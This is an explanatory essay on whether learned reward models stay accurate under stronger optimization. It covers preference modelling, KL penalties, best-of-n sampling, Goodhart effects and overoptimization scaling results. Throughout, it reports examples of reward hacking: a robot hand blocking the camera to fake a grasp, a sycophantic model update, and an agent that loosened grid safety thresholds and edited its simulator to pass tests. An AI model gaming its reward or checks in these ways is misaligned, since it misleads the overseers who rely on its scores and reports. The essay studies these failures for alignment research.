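# Do learned reward models stay accurate under much stronger policy optimization?

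## Reward models, policy optimization and what the assumption says

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each output of an AI system to predict how people would judge it. Developers fit the reward model to records of human preferences, then train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. Formally, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. In most current work, it is a language model that replies to prompts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

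Learned reward models are useful because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, needs a reward for every attempt, and many goals are hard to write as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The team also wrote a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. People could not have watched the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience, so a reward model scored it instead.

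Many plans for aligning more capable systems assume that a learned reward model will keep tracking what people want as the policy gets much better at raising the score the model assigns.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Annotators find it easier to compare two outputs consistently than to grade one output consistently, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observed. The training data for a reward model therefore consist mostly of pairs: one prompt, two outputs, and a note of which output the annotator preferred. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

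P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In chess, a gap in Elo points corresponds to a chance of winning in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

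Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. From this gap of 1, the formula predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook, points out that only differences in score matter, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

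In language-model work, the reward model is usually built from a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that produces a single number. The details vary. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The most important point for the later argument is that the loss includes only the pairs that annotators saw. The score for any other output is an extrapolation, and nothing in the training procedure checks whether it is accurate.

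### Raising the score

A developer can use a reward model to optimize the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Because the reward model scores the policy's own outputs and nobody supplies example answers, training can lead to outputs that no person has written or compared with others.

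Developers commonly hold this process back with a penalty on distance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where the reference policy is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, they explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

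KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures that drift. It is estimated by sampling many outputs from the optimized policy, dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting one, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat. If the starting policy picks between two replies with equal probability and the optimized policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the optimized policy always picked the same reply, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, so a policy could move 5 nats by giving better answers or by giving longer ones.

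Best-of-n sampling raises the score without further training. The developer draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, one that favors high-scoring outputs. If ties and repeated outputs are rare enough to ignore, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

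### Graders, rubrics and fixed checks

Reward models trained on preferences are one of several sources of reward. An AI grader, also called a judge or verifier, is a language model that receives instructions on how to judge one or more outputs and returns a verdict in words or numbers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that an AI grader checks one by one. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Reward models and AI graders are both learned, so both can err on unfamiliar outputs. A rubric's criteria are written text, but a learned model still decides whether an output meets them. A verifiable reward involves no learned judgment, though a test may cover less than its author wanted. An outcome reward model learns from fixed checks to predict whether a solution will turn out correct, and using it in place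 of the check makes the reward a learned one.

In 2026, developers use reward models mainly to tune style, helpfulness and other qualities that are hard to specify. They use AI graders to label preference data and to score outputs directly, and they rely on verifiable rewards where a task permits them.

### What has to carry over

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. Before using a reward model, developers usually test it on held-out comparisons, and a good result shows that the model agrees with annotators about outputs like those it was trained on. Policy optimization relies on the further assumption that this accuracy carries over to the outputs of the optimized policy, so that when optimization raises the average proxy reward, the quality people intended rises too.

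Reward models are usually tested on held-out comparisons from the same policies as their training data. Optimization then changes the policy by selecting for high scores, so its outputs come to differ from those in the test. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they trained on, but that a reward model has to be accurate in situations the policy has never visited. They saw no principled solution to this problem.

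This is also why the usual precautions against overfitting are not enough. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert contrasts this with overoptimization, where the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, while the proxy diverges from the goal. To detect that, an experiment needs to compare the proxy with a more trusted judgment, called the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

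The assumption need not require a perfect reward model. A reward model with many small errors might still improve the policy, but even a few errors might prevent this if optimization ends up selecting the outputs that are scored wrongly.

### Three ways for optimization to be stronger

"Much stronger optimization" is ambiguous, and evidence about one meaning may tell little about another.

Stronger optimization can mean more training against the same reward model, with more rounds of reinforcement learning or a weaker distance penalty. KL divergence is a natural measure of this because it tends to grow as training goes on.

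Stronger optimization can also mean wider search, as when a developer raises n in best-of-n sampling. This can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, so best-of-1,000 will almost never return an output that the starting policy would produce once in a billion tries. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training changes which outputs are probable in the next.

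Optimization may also be stronger because the policy itself is more capable. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argue in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good learning algorithm may turn a slight error in the reward into an intricate, unintended solution. They say a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The reward can be identical in both cases. KL divergence does not capture this difference because it is measured from each policy's own starting point, and a capable starting point may already be close to the intricate solution.

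According to Leike and colleagues, an advantage of reward modeling is that one can plug a more capable agent into the same setup. This is an advantage only if the reward model remains accurate for the new agent. The researchers expected a stronger agent to be more likely to behave in surprising ways, but thought it might also be better at avoiding harmful outcomes.

### Where the assumption came from

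Learning from human preferences predates deep learning's successes, but Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to deep reinforcement learning. Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a simulated robotics task or an Atari game and trained against the latest reward model. People compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the policy's behavior. The system retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The Atari results were more mixed.

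In one experiment, they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. The early comparisons had captured part of the goal, and the policy maximized that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy learns. In later terminology, they wanted on-policy data, which means comparisons of outputs from the current policy.

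OpenAI's post describes a better-known failure from the same project, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly without achieving what the designers intended. The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' preferences correctly, since they did prefer those clips. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues also distinguish between human feedback that is wrong and a reward model that generalizes badly from correct feedback.

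The 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues turned the method into a research agenda for alignment. It starts from the hope that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and from the premise that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks. It also includes a small proof that if aligned behavior is possible in a task, then some reward function rewards only aligned behavior, and a policy that is optimal under that function will be aligned. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether a reward model can represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalize correctly.

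The agenda proposes recursive reward modeling for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Developers train a first agent on human feedback, use it to help people evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and repeat the process. For example, to train an agent that writes a fantasy novel, they would first train assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that a person could judge the novel without reading all of it. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether the mistakes of one agent grow or shrink in the training of the next.

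Leike and colleagues did not think a frozen reward model would be enough. Their paper reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of performance rose while the actual game score plummeted. They called the practical problem of agents gaming the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", though they also pointed to games and control tasks where training on a learned reward had worked.

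The founding papers recommended a reward model that changes along with the policy. The pipeline that became standard for language models is simpler. Liu and colleagues describe it as two stages, in which developers train the reward model and then optimize the policy against it, with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. This pipeline assumes that the reward model stays good enough throughout the second stage. That assumption is weaker than unlimited accuracy but stronger than what the founding papers had defended.

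Learned reward models do not always stay accurate under much stronger policy optimization. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly with a reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The updated model endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, that reward signal had outweighed the main ones in training, yet the offline benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt off.

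### Four versions of the assumption

These cases do not all count against the same claim. Four versions are worth keeping apart.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Fixed model | A reward model that nobody updates stays accurate under any amount of optimization. |
| Limited optimization | A reward model stays accurate up to some stopping point, and developers can find that point. |
| Updated model | The scores stay accurate if developers retrain or strengthen the reward model along with the policy. |
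| Superhuman | The scores stay accurate when the policy is more capable than its evaluators, whether those are people, reward models or AI graders. |

The fixed-model version is the easiest to test and, as a general claim, the easiest to refute. The Pong and Atari results already count against it, but refuting it would not refute the other versions.

Some amount of optimization is always safe, but it may be trivially small. The limited-optimization version of the claim is therefore useful only if the policy improves substantially before the stopping point, and if developers can recognize that point without constant access to gold judgments, which are scarce enough that they trained a reward model instead.

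The updated-model version of the assumption depends on new judgments that arrive quickly enough and cover what the policy is now doing. Those judgments must also be sound. In the robot hand example they were not, even though the policy was not generally more capable than its evaluators. It had found a blind spot in the camera's view.

The superhuman version of the assumption deliberately drops the presupposition that evaluators judge correctly. Retraining can make a reward model agree with its evaluators, but in this version the evaluators themselves may be wrong. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that scales to agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains, so their agenda ultimately needs this version. A small experiment with a known game score offers the least guidance about it.

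## Why optimization finds a reward model's errors

A reward model can score nearly every output correctly and still mislead training, because optimization selects outputs with high scores rather than sampling them at random. An output may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Depending on the kind of error, stronger selection may improve outputs less than the scores suggest, or make them worse.

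### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguished four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied all four to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a policy generates 100 summaries of an article, and the reward model scores some slightly too high and others slightly too low. The top-scoring summary is probably better than average, but its score is probably also too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone, and considers it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can correct for the noise.

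Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where a higher score means a better output. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

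Causal Goodhart can involve the same feature. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, while length itself contributes nothing. A reward model that uses length to predict preferences will do well on ordinary answers, but a policy can then score highly by padding its answers without adding information. Padding never improved answers, even within the range of the training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to be favored in the preference data. It gives a simple example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

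In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extrapolate to models that could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of AI graders and concealed errors among the current forms of reward hacking, alongside simpler ones such as padding and flattery.

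### Why the shape of the noise matters

Regressional Goodhart has an exact formula in the simplest case. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward and the noise are both standard normal, the expected gold reward is half the proxy reward. An output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and an output with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. A developer who took the proxy scores at face value would overestimate the gold reward, but further optimization would still raise it. Noisier scores lower the fraction but never make it negative. Gao and colleagues concluded that if this were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward. In their experiments it rose and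 then fell, which they attributed mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The result depends on the noise having light tails, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks at least exponentially as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The table compares standard normal noise with heavy-tailed noise from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The gold reward is standard normal in both cases.

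| Proxy reward | Expected gold reward, normal noise | Expected gold reward, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed noise, the expected gold reward peaks at a proxy reward between 3 and 4, then falls back toward zero, the average for a randomly chosen output. In this example, a proxy reward of 20 is far more likely to come from a single huge scoring error than from an extraordinarily good output. The decline comes from the heavy tail, not from the noise having three times the variance. With normal noise of the same variance, the expected gold reward would be a quarter of the proxy reward, so it would keep rising as the proxy reward rose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes more generally that if the error follows a power law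 with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

A KL penalty may not prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the rewards of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the errors follow the t-distribution from the table, about one output in 900 million has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 replies gets the same increase with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. The gold reward hardly changes in either case.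 If the rewards were standard normal, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most about 0.55.

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where a policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the policy it started from. They also proved that if the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected gold reward without limit.

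The catastrophic result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought a different outcome was more likely with an ordinary penalty, though they were more worried about setups that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. They also examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and so did one reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The other reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only modest scores, on strings so improbable that using the best of them in 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. This suggests light tails, although no search could cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

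Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward could fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even if reward models have light-tailed errors, because the error depends on quality. That would break the other condition of their reassuring theorem. In one of their examples, a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but its scores for middling outputs are noisy. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs, because a large positive error on one of them is more common than an exceptional output. A reward model can therefore be unbiased and light-tailed and still be a poor target for optimization. Newer guarantees have similar limits. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the loss from an imperfect reward under light-tailed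 noise but leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

### A flaw too rare to show up in testing

Even rare errors can cause trouble. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it scores any output containing a certain odd phrase above everything else, and one output in 10,000 contains that phrase. A random test pair would include an output with the phrase about 0.02% of the time, so a held-out test of 5,000 comparisons would contain about one such pair. Even if the reward model got every such pair wrong, its accuracy would be about 99.98%.

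Best-of-n sampling picks a flawed output whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^n. In the table, gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution for ordinary outputs and equal −3 for flawed ones.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a flawed output | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
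| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63.2% | −0.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% | −3.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At n = 100 it selects outputs very well, but at n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues used in one experiment, it almost always picks one of the worst outputs available. Reinforcement learning can also find the flaw. A run that samples 100,000 outputs from something close to the starting policy will produce the flaw about ten times, and each time training will make it more likely. A policy that always produces the flaw is only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the starting policy.

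The example shows how error differs from regret, which is the gap between the gold reward a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. At n = 60,000, the regret is about 7, although the reward model misjudges only 0.01% of ordinary samples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point, as summarized in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimization. Errors on rare outputs barely affect the test result, but they can matter most once optimization makes those outputs common.

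This also suggests when developers can trust a test result. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so an error rate of one in 10,000 can rise to at most 1% at n = 100. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers would need data covering the outputs that training makes more likely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) finds that when a fixed number of gold labels is used to repair a reward model before optimization, the resulting regret depends on which outputs are labeled. It cites earlier research that found the harm among high-reward outputs, which the starting policy rarely produces.

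### How accurate a proxy would have to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy reward, such as a learned reward model, is hackable. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and optimizing it can never lower the expected true reward.

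Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two rooms clean.

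The attic-and-bedroom proxy, which looked safe, becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.9, earns 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is always hackable when all random policies are allowed, unless it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not prevent this. The result is directly relevant to language models because they choose their words at random.

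Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never move from one policy to the other. The proof also assumes a finite environment. It rules out a guarantee that covers every policy and every route through training, but it gives little indication of how often optimization will do harm.

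Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the true reward can start to fall during training on a proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction initially improves on both. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep increasing the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

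In a two-dimensional example, a reply has some amount of helpfulness and some amount of flattery. The true reward is helpfulness, and the proxy is helpfulness plus flattery. Space is limited, so twice the helpfulness plus the flattery cannot exceed 3. Starting from zero, the policy adds equal amounts of both until it reaches helpfulness 1 and flattery 1, with a proxy reward of 2. With no room left, it can raise the proxy further only by trading each unit of helpfulness for two units of flattery, and training ends at helpfulness 0, flattery 3 and a proxy reward of 3. The proxy rewarded flattery at the same rate throughout, but this did no damage until adding flattery meant removing helpfulness.

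Karwowski and colleagues generated random pairs of rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, and trained policies on one reward as a proxy for the other, the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and did so less often when the angle between the two rewards was small. They also derived a stopping rule that provably prevents the decline if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle. The rule always worked in their tests, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is too low.

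In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), whether stronger optimization did harm depended on whether the score being optimized identified the right design as best. The study used a low-compute simulator score as its proxy, not a learned reward model, to select among designs that language models proposed. It then judged the same selections against two references. As optimization grew stronger, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 against the reference that disagreed with the proxy about the best design, and fell from 0.313 to 0.199 against the one that agreed. Claude Opus 4.5 found the design with the highest proxy score in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and incurred slightly more regret.

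### Very large spaces of outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the argument to its limit: an agent so capable that it finds the best policy for whatever fixed reward it has. They ask how much information about people's preferences the reward must contain for the result to be safe. Under their assumptions, the answer is at least

D / p bits.

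Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that measures how far the required level of safety lies above the level an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take millions of comparisons, or billions if p is one in a billion.

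The factor 1/p arises because the reward must rank a safe outcome highest among whichever outcomes turn out to be possible. Identifying a single safe outcome is not enough, since that outcome will probably turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and edits the simulator. A designer can forbid each trick once someone has noticed it, but cannot list them all in advance.

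The theorem's weakest assumption is that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. This rules out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that a cluster may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. That is doubtful for broad clusters, because a language model can nearly always produce some reply that, for example, cites a nonexistent paper. For that cluster p is close to 1, and if all the relevant clusters are this broad, the bound almost vanishes. The theorem is a serious warning about an unlimited optimizer with a fixed reward in a world where values do not generalize neatly, but it does not show that present reward models need billions of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues also proved that optimizing even a reward that contains little information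 can improve on the starting point if the optimization is weak enough.

### Proxies that are good enough near the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a weaker requirement, that a proxy be positively correlated with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong on other behavior. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did.

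Under this definition, they proved that optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty on distance from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Their theory supports using a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. To compute it, one divides each behavior's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the base policy's behavior. They apply this measure to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions.

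Squaring the ratios greatly increases the penalty for very large ones. The policy that always produces the one-in-10,000 flaw has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. The policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors in 1% of its replies has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 90,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages policies that a KL penalty penalizes only lightly. It equally discourages excellent outputs that the base policy almost never produces, which limits how much a policy can improve.

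### Average accuracy and the failures that training amplifies

The CriticHack study by Luo and colleagues directly tests whether good average accuracy can hide the errors that matter. They trained robot policies against reward models that judge camera images. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure. The simulator recorded what actually happened, so they could check the reward models' scores against it.

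Before policy training, the reward model Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was higher because in more than three quarters of the failures the robot had achieved little, and Robometer easily told those apart from successes.

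Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures. On a physical robot, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training against Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on task completion.

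The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both types grew at the expense of low-scoring failures. The reward model did not have to rank the wrong drawer above the right one for this to happen. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most. In some runs with a more restricted policy, wrong-object failures received the highest scores and displaced the successes.

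This rule needs only the starting policy's behavior, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and they considered three arrangements of the cubes. The rule flagged one, and training there raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. They also found a fix for training in simulation that removed the amplification in both tasks. It returns every object the instruction does not name to its original place, renders the images again and scores those.

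These experiments cover two robot tasks and reward models that stayed fixed during training. The mathematics applies more widely, and Luo and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who use the same condition to explain how RLHF makes language models more sycophantic. However, the check works only if someone knows which failure to label and that failure occurs in the sample. A flaw that affects one output in 10,000 would be missing from about 95% of samples of 512 trials, the largest number that Luo and colleagues used for a check.

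## How far a fixed reward model can be optimized

In an early measurement on language models, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used one reward model to train several policies to summarize Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

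That refutes the fixed-model version of the assumption for one reward model, but a developer can't use it to predict where the peak lies for another. Predicting the peak requires a formula, and fitting one takes many data points, each of which requires new human comparisons.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The gold model scored pairs of outputs from a policy, and the researchers always recorded the higher-scoring output as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

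They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model at every stage. Both scores started at an average of zero, and one unit of gold reward equaled one standard deviation of the gold scores. Because gold judgments cost almost nothing, they could track how scores changed throughout optimization and compare dozens of reward models.

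### Two curves and their peaks

The gold reward R followed a different formula for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how steeply the gold reward rises, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

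*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. When each output's probability is multiplied by e^(t × proxy reward) and the probabilities are rescaled, the average gold reward changes in proportion to t for small t, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to t². The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. The slope of gain against that square root is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold rewards, times the standard deviation of the gold reward. If gold rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect proxy has a slope of 1.41, and a slope of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

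The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, equals zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the KL divergence is α²/4β² and the gold reward is α²/4β. The table works through an example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
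| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0.00 |

The peak is very flat. It is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples, but best-of-100 reaches 94% of the maximum and best-of-60,000 still reaches 93%. With the flawed reward model in the earlier example, by contrast, gold reward collapsed between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. A smooth formula describes reward models whose errors become gradually more common as scores rise, so it would not predict such a collapse.

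For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). This peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, again for illustration, the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering β by a quarter, to 0.3, moves it to 106 nats. The same change in the best-of-n formula would move the peak by a factor of only 1.8. Calculating a stopping point for reinforcement learning therefore requires a precise estimate of β, which takes gold judgments to obtain.

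Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support because they had already seen later data when they chose its form, although they fitted it only to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of training. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an additional constant.

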